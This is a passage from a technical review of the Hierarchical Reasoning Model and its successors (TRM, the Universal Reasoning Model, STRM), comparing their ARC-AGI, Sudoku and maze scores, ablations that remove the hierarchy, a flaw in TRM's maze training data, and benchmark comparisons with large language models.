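Unlike CompressARC, HRM has to train on altered copies of a task to learn that rotated or recoloured versions follow an equivalent rule. With 1,000 copies, a task with three example pairs yields about 3,000 training pairs.

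ARC Prize found that HRM needed far fewer copies. With 300 copies per task, it reached nearly its best score, and with 30 it came within 4% of that score. At 30 copies, the same task yields only about 90 training pairs.

HRM trains on altered copies of each puzzle, and it also answers altered versions of each test grid and takes a vote. ARC Prize varied the number of training copies and the number of votes separately, except that HRM can't vote over more versions than it trained on, because the extra versions would have no labels. Reducing the number of votes lowered the score less than reducing the number of training copies, and models that had trained on many copies lost the least when they voted over only a few versions. Most of the benefit of the copies therefore seems to come from training on them rather than from the vote over 1,000 answers.

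### What carries over to other Sudokus

The Sudoku and maze scores are easier to interpret as tests of generalisation. Puzzles of each type follow the same rules, and HRM doesn't need to train on the puzzles it will be tested on. Wang and colleagues made sure no Sudoku in the test set was a training puzzle with the digits swapped or the rows rearranged. When HRM solves a test puzzle, it is therefore applying something it learned from other puzzles.

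What HRM learned is closely tied to the 9 by 9 grid. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that HRM and TRM both scored zero on 4 by 4 Sudokus, which are easy enough for children. Without further training, the models could not attempt larger grids, such as 25 by 25, because they have no symbols for numbers above 9. The paper treats the failure on small grids as proof that the models never learned the rules of Sudoku. That may be too strong, since a network could learn correct rules for nine digits and 3 by 3 boxes but be unable to adapt them to four digits and 2 by 2 boxes. A person who understood the rules could adapt them easily, though.

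In the same experiments, OpenAI's open language model GPT-OSS-20B had roughly the opposite strengths. Without tools, it solved the 4 by 4 puzzles perfectly, was unreliable on 9 by 9 puzzles, and produced nothing meaningful on larger grids. HRM and TRM both beat it on the size they were trained on.

Conventional programs can already solve these Sudokus and mazes. The scores help show how well a network can learn such a procedure from examples.

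### The comparison with language models in 2025

Wang and colleagues presented HRM as outperforming much larger language models. On ARC, its lead depended on which models and tasks they compared. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, as Liao and Gu note, but it used a large amount of computation and training data from across the internet. By the time Jolicoeur-Martineau published TRM later in 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had reached 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

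The published scores also came from different sets of tasks. Wang and colleagues took the language models' ARC results from the official leaderboard, and *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) notes that leaderboard scores come from the semi-private set, while HRM's came from the public one. On semi-private tasks, HRM scored 32% and 2%, slightly below o3-mini-high's 34.5% and 3.0%. HRM's lead over o3-mini-high therefore disappears, though the differences are too small to show that o3-mini-high was better.

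On Sudoku and mazes the gap was much larger, and HRM solved puzzles that the tested language models could not. But HRM had trained on a thousand puzzles of exactly the kind in the test and could do nothing else. The language models were general systems that received each puzzle through a company's ordinary interface, without special training. Such training was not enough by itself, since the ordinary transformer had the same training as HRM and also scored zero. A fair comparison of HRM with language models as a type of system would require training a language model on the same puzzles.

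### Current models on the same puzzles

Language models have since overtaken HRM by a wide margin on both versions of ARC. The table gives semi-private scores, most from ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to November 20, 2026.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | HRM | 32% | 2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 87.5% | 42.4% |
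| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was especially fast. As of December 2025, the best verified commercial model had scored 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models, which all score 98.5%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the benchmark's original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize has moved on to ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. GPT-6.2 already scores 100% on it.

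HRM is far smaller than any of these models. Even Qwen3.8-27B, one of the smaller ones, has about a thousand times as many parameters. Not every recent model beats HRM. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which ARC Prize listed in October 2026, scored 22.7% and 1.9%.

HRM is small, but it is not cheap to use on ARC. In results that ARC Prize posted under the heading *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort setting solved 88.0% of ARC-AGI-1 for $0.67 per task, less than half of what HRM cost. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved 62.22% for $1.68 per task, while HRM solved 2% at the same price. HRM's price includes training the whole model from scratch, whereas the price of Opus 4.8 is for running a model that Anthropic had already trained at great expense. These are still the relevant prices for someone with a new set of ARC tasks to solve.

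The evidence on Sudoku is older. *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, from May 2026, repeats the 0% scores on Sudoku-Extreme and takes them as a sign that large-scale pretraining does not carry over to this kind of reasoning. But the scores come from the HRM and TRM papers and are for models from early 2025, so they can't support a conclusion about current models.

*MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 22.5% of Sudokus given as pictures when told only whether its answer was valid, and 36.5% when given more detailed feedback from a constraint solver. These results are not comparable with HRM's 55.0%, because the puzzles were different and GPT-5.5 had to read the board from an image. OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

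Anyone running a new comparison would also have to decide whether the language model may write and run programs. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that it gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code while the model played the games. In one game that resembled a maze with guards and patrols, the model wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting where the patrols would move. A model that can do this could also write a standard search program for Sudoku-Extreme or Maze-Hard, and its score would then reflect its programming more than its ability to work through a grid unaided.

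## Experiments that remove the hierarchy

Replacing HRM's two modules with something simpler, while leaving the training procedure unchanged, directly tests what the modules contribute. ARC Prize did this in August 2025, two months after the HRM paper appeared, and other groups followed. Most of these experiments keep the outer refinement loop, so the replacements are still recurrent and the experiments compare a loop around two levels with a loop around one.

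### A transformer in place of the two modules

ARC Prize replaced HRM's modules with a transformer, which came within about five percentage points of HRM on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize had not tuned any training settings for the transformer, so this gap may overstate HRM's advantage.

The two models performed equally well with one segment. HRM led with more segments, but its lead shrank as the number grew further. HRM runs 24 layers per segment, whereas an eight-layer transformer of the same size runs eight. ARC Prize suggests that this extra computation explains part of HRM's lead, and that the lead shrinks because extra computation brings diminishing returns. But then the lead should have been largest with one segment, where HRM had none.

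ARC Prize also changed how often each module updates. HRM usually runs two cycles of two low-level updates each, and both more and fewer updates lowered the score. If HRM benefited from letting the fast module work longer under a fixed plan, more low-level updates might have helped. But the score could also have dropped because the other training settings suit the usual schedule.

ARC-AGI may be an insensitive test of the hierarchy, because most of HRM's parameters lie outside the two modules. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.3 million parameters in HRM's network and 448.7 million in its table of task labels. Replacing the modules therefore changes only about 6% of the parameters, and the versions with and without the hierarchy can both store information about each task in the table.

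ARC Prize does not state how many times it trained each model, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. The experiment makes it unlikely that the hierarchy produces most of HRM's ARC score, but the hierarchy may still provide a small benefit. The experiment did not cover Sudoku or mazes.

### What the outer loop contributes

The outer loop made a much larger difference. When ARC Prize raised the maximum number of segments in training from one to two, which allows a single refinement, the score rose by 13 points. Raising the maximum from one to eight doubled the score.

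ARC Prize then separated the loop's effect in training from its effect at test time. It trained a model with up to 16 segments and tested it with 1, 4, 8 and 16. With only one segment at test time, this model scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. Adding segments at test time helped much less. The loop therefore helps mainly by improving the network during training, and less by giving it more computation at test time. One plausible reason for the training gain is that the loop trains the network on many unfinished states.

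Running a model for longer at test time can help more on other puzzles. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues ran their own recursive model for more segments than in training, it improved most on Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles and only slightly on mazes and ARC-AGI.

### Why the HRM paper found a twofold gain

The twofold gain over a transformer that Wang and colleagues reported on ARC-AGI-1 is compatible with ARC Prize's five-point gap because the two comparisons used different transformer baselines. Wang and colleagues say theirs kept HRM's training setup, but they credit the gain to the hierarchical framework and adaptive halting together. A model can choose when to halt only if it runs in successive segments, so their transformer apparently lacked the outer loop and answered after a single pass.

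Wang and colleagues therefore changed both the modules and the loop, while ARC Prize changed only the modules. The loop alone is enough to account for the doubling, because half of the 41% that HRM scores with the full loop is about 20%, close to the 21.0% that Wang and colleagues' transformer scored without the loop.

### An eight-layer model with no high-level module

Ge and colleagues ran a similar test on Sudoku. They removed the high-level module and its state, and doubled the low-level module from four layers to eight to keep the model the same size. The result is a plain eight-layer transformer that runs once per segment inside HRM's outer loop. Throughout training, its accuracy was similar to HRM's or slightly better. The run took 1 hour 48 minutes on an A100 GPU, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM.

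ARC Prize's transformer did less computation than HRM and performed slightly worse, so HRM's advantage could have come from its hierarchy, its extra computation, or both. Ge and colleagues' model also did less computation but performed about as well as HRM, so neither the hierarchy nor the extra computation gave HRM an advantage in that comparison.

HRM's one-step gradient may explain why removing the hierarchy reduced performance so little. It directly trains only the last eight layers of each segment. Ge and colleagues' model in effect keeps eight trained layers and drops the four module calls that precede them in HRM.

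The result also helps explain why an eight-layer transformer scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme in the HRM paper. If a transformer of that size can perform about as well as HRM on Sudoku once it runs inside the loop, the baseline probably failed because it had no loop.

Ge and colleagues show training curves for only one kind of puzzle and do not say how many runs they made or whether they tuned either model. HRM's Sudoku accuracy also varies between studies (55.0% in the original paper, 63.9% in a later rerun), so the experiment cannot rule out a difference of several points between the two models. It also does not show that every flat design will work, since TRM did much worse on Sudoku when its creator reduced it to one state.

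### Learned halting

Wang and colleagues credit their twofold gain partly to adaptive halting. To isolate its effect, they compared HRM with a version that always ran the maximum number of segments, using their full set of 3.8 million training Sudokus. Accuracy was about the same, but the halting version used far fewer segments on average. ARC Prize found that halting during training also reduced the number of segments per task on ARC-AGI-1, and that it scored only a few points better than a fixed 16 segments.

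ARC Prize left open whether the learned rule could also improve accuracy at test time. In Ge and colleagues' Sudoku tests it did not.

Halting therefore saves computation but adds little accuracy. Most of the twofold gain must come from something else, most likely the repeated, separately graded segments.

### The Universal Reasoning Model

If the loop accounts for most of HRM's performance, a model built around a single loop should match or beat it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Universal Reasoning Model*. It runs a four-layer transformer eight times per segment on a single state, inside the same kind of outer loop as HRM's. They also added a short convolution to each layer, which mixes the numbers at neighbouring positions in the sequence, and did not send the error signal back through the first two of the eight passes.

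HRM and TRM were also retrained using the released code. The table gives scores for a single answer, a stricter standard than the two attempts usually allowed on ARC-AGI.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 34.4% | 5.4% | 63.9% |
| TRM | 40.0% | 4.6% | 66.8% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 77.6% |

Without either addition, the plain loop scored 40.0% on ARC-AGI-1, the same as TRM and 5.6 points more than HRM. Most of the Universal Reasoning Model's lead over HRM therefore comes from the two additions, neither of which involves slow and fast levels. Other details inside the layers mattered just as much. Replacing one of the nonlinear functions lowered the score of a version without the convolution from 45.3% to 29.8%.

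The plain loop's 5.6-point lead over HRM may come from how it is trained rather than from having one level. HRM sends the error signal back through only its last two module calls, while the plain loop sends it through all eight passes. When Gao and colleagues varied this in a two-layer version of their loop, it scored 22.5% with the signal going through only the last pass, 34.3% with the last two, 39.5% with the last five and 36.3% with all eight. So with the signal limited to two passes, a flat loop with a quarter of HRM's layers did about as well as HRM. This gives no sign that the hierarchy helps, and it suggests that HRM scores lower because its error signal goes through only two calls, not because it has two levels.

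Gao and colleagues also compared looped and ordinary transformers at equal compute on ARC-AGI-1. Four layers run eight times scored 40.0%, while 32 separate layers run once scored 23.8%, despite having eight times as many parameters. An ordinary eight-layer transformer as wide as HRM scored 8.5%, and only 12.8% within ten attempts. ARC Prize's transformer of about the same size came within five points of HRM with two attempts, so Gao and colleagues probably trained their ordinary transformers with a weaker procedure. Their results support reusing layers, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

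The study reports no repeated runs. Gao and colleagues attribute small departures from published scores to randomness, but they measured 66.8% for TRM on Sudoku, more than 20 points below the 87.4% its creator reported. The models also differ in compute. The Universal Reasoning Model runs 32 layers per segment, compared with HRM's 24, and Glass and colleagues note that it has twice as many layers as TRM and trained for twice as long. Gao and colleagues show that a model without a hierarchy can score well above HRM, but they did not test whether adding a slow level would improve their own model.

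### Retraining the models in one pipeline

Shakhvalieva and colleagues tried to remove such differences by training HRM, TRM and the Universal Reasoning Model (URM) on the same data and scoring them the same way. They used the three familiar kinds of puzzle and added two more. In the Game of Life, a fixed rule determines which cells of a grid are alive at the next step, and the model must predict the grid after a given number of steps. In the arithmetic puzzles, the model receives some numbers and a result and must restore the missing operators. For example, given 3, 4 and 12, the answer is a multiplication sign.

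| Task | Ordinary transformer | HRM | TRM | URM | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 77.6% | 98.4% |
| Maze-Hard | 8.0% | 71.1% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 84.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 33.5% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 53.3% | 59.5% |
| Game of Life | 8.2% | 5.0% | 7.1% | 55.4% | 66.1% |
| Arithmetic, results up to 101 | 78.5% | 92.0% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Arithmetic, results from 102 to 201 | 7.5% | 13.8% | 36.2% | 28.5% | 71.2% |

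On the Game of Life, HRM and TRM did no better than an ordinary eight-layer transformer without a loop. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' new model did best, and like HRM and TRM it has a slow state and a fast one. Models with two levels scored from 5% to 66% on this task, so something other than the number of levels must explain most of the variation.

Only one of Shakhvalieva and colleagues' experiments isolates part of the hierarchy. They trained their model once with a single network serving both levels and once with separate networks, keeping the total parameter count the same. The shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, the separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life, and there was almost no difference on arithmetic. They conclude that an explicit hierarchy is unnecessary, but both versions kept two states updating at different rates. The experiment therefore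 shows that the planner and executor don't need separate parameters, but it doesn't test whether a model needs a planner and an executor at all.

Some routine training choices had much larger effects. To save memory, training programs often split a large batch of examples into parts and add up the results before adjusting the parameters. On the Game of Life, processing 8,192 examples at once gave 63.2% on problems outside the training range, compared with 37.7% when the batch was split into four parts. An effect of this size could easily hide any benefit of a second level, or be mistaken for one.

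The new model's lead over HRM may also have other causes. Shakhvalieva and colleagues chose its training settings separately for each task but kept the older models' original settings. The new model also does twice as much calculation per segment as HRM. Three runs from different random starts support its Sudoku and Game of Life scores, but the comparison of shared and separate networks has no reported repeats. Across the three runs, the basic version's Game of Life scores had a standard deviation of about three points. Changes to stabilise training reduced this to about 0.1.

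The older models' scores are harder to trust. Shakhvalieva and colleagues say they used the full Sudoku training set, but their retrained HRM solved only half of the test puzzles, while Wang and colleagues' HRM was nearly perfect with the same training set. Several other scores, including TRM's 87.4% on Sudoku and HRM's 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, exactly match the published figures, although the table lists them as results of retraining. It is also unclear whether URM is a flat baseline here, because Shakhvalieva and colleagues list it with three high-level cycles of six low-level updates, while Gao and colleagues' original repeats one block on one state.

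### Adding a third level

Neri and colleagues instead added a level to each of the three models. The new intermediate state updates after every two updates of the fast state and uses the same network, so the number of parameters stayed the same. The change increased the low-level network's calls from 4 to 24 per segment in HRM but did not affect the number of calls in TRM and URM.

The extra level brought no consistent improvement on ARC-AGI-1. But Neri and colleagues trained on a single GPU, with far less computation than the original studies, and every version solved almost no tasks completely. They acknowledge that their results don't settle whether the extra level helps, and they propose a larger test with several random starts and success criteria set in advance.

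### The response from HRM's designers

HRM's designers, Wang and colleagues, discussed the experiments with ARC Prize, but the only answer of theirs that ARC Prize reports is about the task labels, not the hierarchy. In their own paper, they measured differences between the two modules after training, but described the evidence as correlational and left open whether the model needs those differences.

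They also warn that intervening on a module can disrupt training, which makes the result hard to interpret. The objection is fair when a modified model does worse, because the disruption may be the cause. It is weaker against Ge and colleagues' result, because their model without a high-level module trained normally and did about as well as HRM.

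## Simpler models with one network or one state

Replacing HRM's modules with a plain transformer shows how well a model can do without the hierarchy, but not which parts of the hierarchy might be worth keeping. Two later models, both simplified versions of HRM, provide better evidence on this. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one network in place of the two modules but keeps two states. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass et al., November 2026) introduced STRM, which has one network and one state, with some parts of the state changing quickly and others slowly.

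### How TRM works

Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM a single two-layer network, while each of HRM's modules has four layers. TRM's Sudoku version has 5 million parameters. TRM keeps HRM's two states but renames the low-level state z_L to z and the high-level state z_H to y.

One cycle consists of seven calls to the network, f:

z ← f( z + y + x ), six times

y ← f( y + z ), once

As before, x is the puzzle. The network receives no label for the state it is updating, but the sum includes x only when the network updates z, so the network can learn to treat the two cases differently.

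A segment runs this cycle three times, for a total of 21 calls and an effective depth of 42 layers. The first two cycles improve the states without training. In the third, the error signal goes back through all seven calls, whereas HRM's goes back through only two. The outer refinement loop is the same as HRM's.

TRM uses a simpler halting rule than HRM, estimating only the probability that its current answer is correct. During training, it moves on to another puzzle once that probability passes 50%. Because it doesn't estimate the value of continuing, it avoids the extra segment that HRM runs for every parameter update. For testing, TRM uses a running average of its parameters over many training steps, which makes its accuracy less likely to collapse on small datasets.

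### The planner as the current answer

HRM's designers describe z_H as the state of a slow planner. Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets it as the current answer in numerical form, and z_L as the intermediate reasoning that leads to the next answer. In an example from Sudoku-Extreme, applying the output network to z_H produced the solution, but applying it to z_L did not.

This interpretation explains why TRM has two states. Without z, the model would have no record of how it reached its current answer, and without y, it would have to store that answer in z along with the reasoning. Similarly, a person might solve a Sudoku by working on scrap paper and occasionally copying out a fresh grid.

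The answer y can still guide the reasoning, because every update of z uses y. If y has a 4 in an uncertain cell, the next six updates can work out what follows from the 4 and perhaps find a contradiction. A proposed answer can therefore serve as a provisional assumption but, unlike a plan, it doesn't specify what the network should work on next.

Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, found a similar division in a model that combines TRM's shared network with HRM's one-step gradient. They passed both states through the output network after every update. On Sudoku and mazes, the high-level state always gave a complete answer, even when it was wrong. The low-level state left some cells undecided, and which cells these were changed from one update to the next. The pattern appeared in all five training runs for each puzzle. However, the model is trained only on answers from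 the high-level state, so the output network may misrepresent what the low-level state contains.

This interpretation fits HRM less well on mazes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* used interventions to show that z_H carries the solution on Sudoku, but z_L carries it on mazes.

### Removing parts of TRM

Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one feature of TRM at a time and measured accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

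| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full TRM | 87.4% |
| HRM's halting method | 86.1% |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4% |
| No averaging of parameters | 79.9% |
| Four layers, three updates of z per cycle | 79.5% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| Attention between cells | 74.7% |
| Two cycles with two updates of z each | 73.7% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% |

The one-step gradient lowers TRM's accuracy the most, almost to HRM's 55.0%. This suggests that HRM's main weakness on Sudoku is the short path of its error signal. Sending the signal through only the last four of the seven calls did no better than using all seven. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried searching for a fixed point, which would have better justified the one-step gradient, but this slowed training and lowered accuracy.

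TRM's greater depth explains little of its lead. TRM scored 81.9% with 20 layers per segment, while HRM scored 55.0% with 24. HRM's best score at any depth tested was 62.3%.

Part of TRM's lead on Sudoku comes from a feature that suits the puzzle. The best Sudoku version uses learned connections between fixed positions in the grid instead of attention, which computes where each cell gets information. This version solved no mazes. With attention, as in HRM, TRM scored 74.7% on Sudoku, still almost 20 points above HRM.

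Giving y and z separate networks lowered TRM's score by five points, but it also doubled the number of parameters. The four-layer version, which also has twice as many parameters, scored eight points lower at a similar depth. TRM may therefore do worse with separate networks only because a larger model overfits 1,000 puzzles more easily. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues kept the total number of parameters the same, neither arrangement was consistently better. Shen and colleagues' single-network model averaged 60.0% on Sudoku with HRM's one-step gradient and half as many parameters as HRM, so a single network can match HRM even without TRM's better gradient.

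### Why the number of states is hard to test

Jolicoeur-Martineau takes the results for one and seven states as evidence that two is the natural number of states. But both versions change more than the number of states. The one-state version adds the puzzle at every call and takes its answer from the latest output, which removes both the slow update and the separate answer.

The seven-state version splits z into six parts. Each part and y update once per cycle, so all seven states run at the same speed. Neri and colleagues point out that no slower state combines repeated updates of a faster one. The drop to 77.6% therefore isn't evidence against a hierarchy with more levels.

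Shen and colleagues found that a second state helps only if the network can distinguish which state it is updating. Their one-state model scored 51.1% on Sudoku, compared with 60.0% for their standard two-state model. When they added the puzzle to both kinds of update, the two-state model's score fell to 52.1%. The low-level state still updated twice as often as the high-level one, so the difference in speed alone did not help.

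Adding the puzzle only to the high-level updates worked almost as well as the standard arrangement, at 58.7%. Adding it to both the high-level and low-level updates, but with a learned marker for the current state at the start of the sequence, worked almost as well too, at 58.2%. All of these figures are averages over five runs. On mazes, the versions with unequal puzzle inputs averaged only about three points higher than those with equal inputs, and most of the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

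Whether two states work better than one also depends on the training method. *Equilibrium Reasoners* reports that, when training used learned halting, the model with two states at different speeds scored 84.8% on Sudoku and the model with one state scored 73.9%. But when the error signal went back through the whole computation, the model with one state did better.

### TRM's scores on ARC-AGI

TRM with attention has 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, about four points more than HRM, and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, about three points more. The work won the $50,000 first prize for papers in the competition that *ARC Prize 2025* describes.

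ARC Prize retrained TRM with the official code to verify its performance. It reports 40% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.76 per task and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.10 per task, but doesn't say which set of tasks it used. ARC Prize also verified HRM's score on ARC-AGI-1, which was 32%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 7.8% for TRM, which is a self-reported score on public tasks.

Roye-Azar and colleagues examined the ARC-AGI-1 model from this verification. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, it scored 40.00% with a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, but 29.25% when it answered each original puzzle once. With the vote, accuracy was 38.25% after the first recursion step, and further steps added about two points. When given the wrong task label, the model solved no tasks. TRM therefore depends on labels learned in advance, as HRM does, and gains little from repeated updates at test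 time on these puzzles.

Training each of ARC Prize's models took 20 to 30 hours on eight H100 GPUs, far more computation than the competition allowed. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) instead trained a TRM on 1,280 public tasks beforehand, then fine-tuned it on the competition's tasks within the permitted time. The model scored 6.67% on semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The competition's winning entry, which was not a TRM, scored 24% on the private set.

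Wang and Reid (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, largely reproduced TRM's results except on mazes, with 43.88% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.4% on Sudoku. TRM scored 60.8% on Maze-Hard, well below the 85.3% that Jolicoeur-Martineau reported, and accuracy in their maze experiments varied between 6% and 85% from one saved checkpoint to another.

### The error in TRM's maze data

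Glass and colleagues found a fault in the maze training data that may explain this instability. TRM trains on rotated and reflected copies of each maze and its solution. The transformed solution is still a shortest route, but many mazes have several shortest routes, and the benchmark accepts only one.

Suppose the start is at the top left of an open rectangle and the goal is at the bottom right. Going right and then down takes as many steps as going down and then right. If the program that made the benchmark always chooses the route that goes right first, that route is the correct answer. Reflecting the maze across its diagonal turns the answer into a route that goes down first. The reflected maze looks just like the original, but its answer would be marked wrong on the test.

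Glass and colleagues recomputed the path for every transformed maze, using the benchmark's own rule for choosing between equal routes. TRM then reached 94.5% at its best checkpoints, averaged over two runs, compared with the published 85.3%. Some of this gain may come from changes they made to TRM's training settings rather than from the correction. They report 84.6% without any transformed mazes and 11.7% with the faulty ones. It is unclear how the original model reached 85.3% with faulty data. That score may have come from an unusually good checkpoint, since Wang and Reid's scores also peaked at about 85%.

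The correction amounts to about ten points, nearly as much as TRM's published lead over HRM on mazes. HRM did not train on transformed mazes, so the error did not affect its score. *Equilibrium Reasoners* avoids the problem by using mazes with only one shortest route. TRM solved 44.9% of these and HRM 0.3%, so TRM's advantage doesn't depend on the ambiguous mazes.

### One state with many speeds

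STRM has a single state, s, with 512 numbers for each cell, called channels. At every call, the network produces a new value for each channel, and STRM mixes it with the old value:

s ← (1 − a) · s + a · f( norm(s) + x )

The function norm rescales the state to keep the network's input within a steady range. Each channel has its own fixed rate, a. A channel with a rate of 1 keeps only the latest output, while one with a lower rate keeps an average of past outputs, weighted toward recent ones.

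For example, suppose a positive output favours a 4 in some cell and a negative output favours a 7. Two channels start at 0 and receive the same outputs. The fast one has a rate of 1 and the slow one a rate of 0.2.

| Call | Network output | Fast channel | Slow channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |

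At the fourth call, the network's output briefly changes to −1, which favours the 7. The fast channel switches to the 7 immediately, while the slow channel weakens but still favours the 4. A second −1 in a row would have made the slow channel slightly negative, so it can still switch if the network keeps producing the opposite sign. In a real model, each channel receives its own output, which rarely has such a simple meaning.

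STRM's rates range from 1 to 1/49. In the slowest channel, an output from 30 calls earlier still has 54% of the weight of the latest one. The network reads the whole state at every call, but the output network reads only the slower half of the channels. Information in the fast channels can therefore affect the answer only by passing into the slow ones. In this respect, the fast channels resemble TRM's z and the slow ones resemble its y.

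During training, STRM also speeds up or slows down its channels by a random amount for each puzzle. The network can learn which channels are slow, but it can't rely on their exact speeds. The designers set the order of speeds in advance, as in the Clockwork RNN. Unlike the Clockwork RNN, STRM updates every channel at every call and changes the slow ones less. It has no inner cycle that must finish before a slow update.

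### STRM against a retuned TRM

Glass and colleagues retuned TRM before comparing it with STRM, and this raised TRM's best Sudoku score from 87.4% to 88.3%. On the Sudoku, maze and pencil-puzzle tests, both models used the same data, number of parameters and amount of computation per segment. The pencil puzzles are six types of logic puzzle on 10 by 10 grids. For ARC-AGI, the table gives TRM's published scores.

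| Test | TRM | STRM |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, best checkpoint | 88.3% | 92.1% |
| Sudoku-Extreme, end of training | 77.3% | 91.2% |
| Pencil puzzles, best checkpoint | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Maze-Hard, best checkpoint | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 7.8% | 8.3% |

The Sudoku scores are averages over two runs. TRM's accuracy fell late in training, to 70.0% in one run and 84.6% in the other, while STRM's stayed within about a point of its best. This decline may partly explain why published scores for TRM vary so much. Glass and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using some of the test puzzles, so the scores for those checkpoints are slightly too high for both models.

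STRM did better than TRM on all six types of pencil puzzle, although TRM had only one training run on them. The two models were about equal on mazes. The difference on ARC-AGI-2 was less than one task out of 120. Running STRM for 64 segments instead of 16 at test time raised its Sudoku score to 96.7%.

### Which parts of STRM help

Glass and colleagues also removed parts of STRM. The scores below are averages over two Sudoku runs, measured at or near the end of training.

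| Version | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRM | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Output network reads all channels | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| One shared rate of 1/7 | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| No averaging | 99.3% | 55.0% |

Averaging matters most in STRM. Without it, the model is a plain loop that solves almost every training puzzle but only about half of the test puzzles. Using the same averaging rate for every channel recovers 27 points, so most of the benefit comes from keeping some memory of earlier outputs.

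Using a range of speeds and reading the answer only from the slow channels together add another nine points. A model with one shared rate has no slower channels to read from, so the fairest way to test the range of speeds is to compare that model with one that has the range but whose output network reads every channel. The version with the range scored five points higher. Restricting the output to the slow channels then added about four. This gain is the least certain, because the two runs that read every channel scored 83.4% and 90.5%, and the higher score is about the same as the full model's weaker run.

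The exact speeds matter less. Accuracy was about 90% when the slowest rate was 1/75 or 1/100, and 87.1% when it was 1/13, though these were single runs with slightly different training settings. Removing the random speed changes lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

### Slow memory and overfitting

The training scores suggest that slow memory helps by limiting overfitting. The version without averaging does best on the training puzzles and worst on new ones. If the answer depends only on the latest output, training may be able to adjust the last few calls to reproduce memorised solutions. Averaging over many calls makes this harder because the earlier calls also contribute to the answer.

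TRM's ablations fit this explanation, since larger networks did worse than smaller ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau also suspected that using a small network repeatedly helps by reducing overfitting, but had no theory to support this.

Another looped model, the Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoner, was much less accurate when trained on fewer puzzles. When Glass and colleagues trained it on the usual 1,000 Sudokus, it solved nearly all of them, but its test accuracy peaked at 73.6% and fell to 14.7% by the end of training. Its designers had reported 96.6% after training it on 5,000 different puzzles.

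If slow memory mainly limits overfitting, STRM's advantage should shrink as the training set grows. Glass and colleagues did not test this by varying the number of training Sudokus. STRM kept a clear lead on the pencil puzzles with 9,305 training puzzles, but these were divided among six types.

### Separate modules and separate timescales

HRM gives planning and execution their own networks and lets some information change more slowly than the rest. These experiments separate the two ideas. TRM and Shen and colleagues' model show that separate networks are unnecessary on these puzzles. STRM shows that slow and fast memory can help even within a single state.

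A loop can also be improved without slow memory. The Universal Reasoning Model beat HRM with a single state and no slow part. Glass and colleagues also describe the Simple Recursive Model, by Liao and Poggio, which has one state and adds information from that state at the start of the segment to every update. It seems to perform about as well as TRM on Sudoku, although Glass and colleagues could judge this only from a graph. Access to earlier results may be what helps, and a slowly changing state is one way to provide it.

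STRM's results also give little support to the idea of a slow planner. Its slow channels only average the network's output, and the network runs at the same pace for every channel. The slow channels might contain something like a plan, but no separate slow process creates it.

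## Measurements and interventions inside trained models

Simpler models can match HRM's scores, but a trained HRM might still divide its work between a planner and an executor. Researchers have tested for this division by recording the states of trained models and altering those states partway through a puzzle.

### The comparison with mouse cortex

Wang and colleagues compared the two modules using the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a set of states varies in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions of variation, then

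PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

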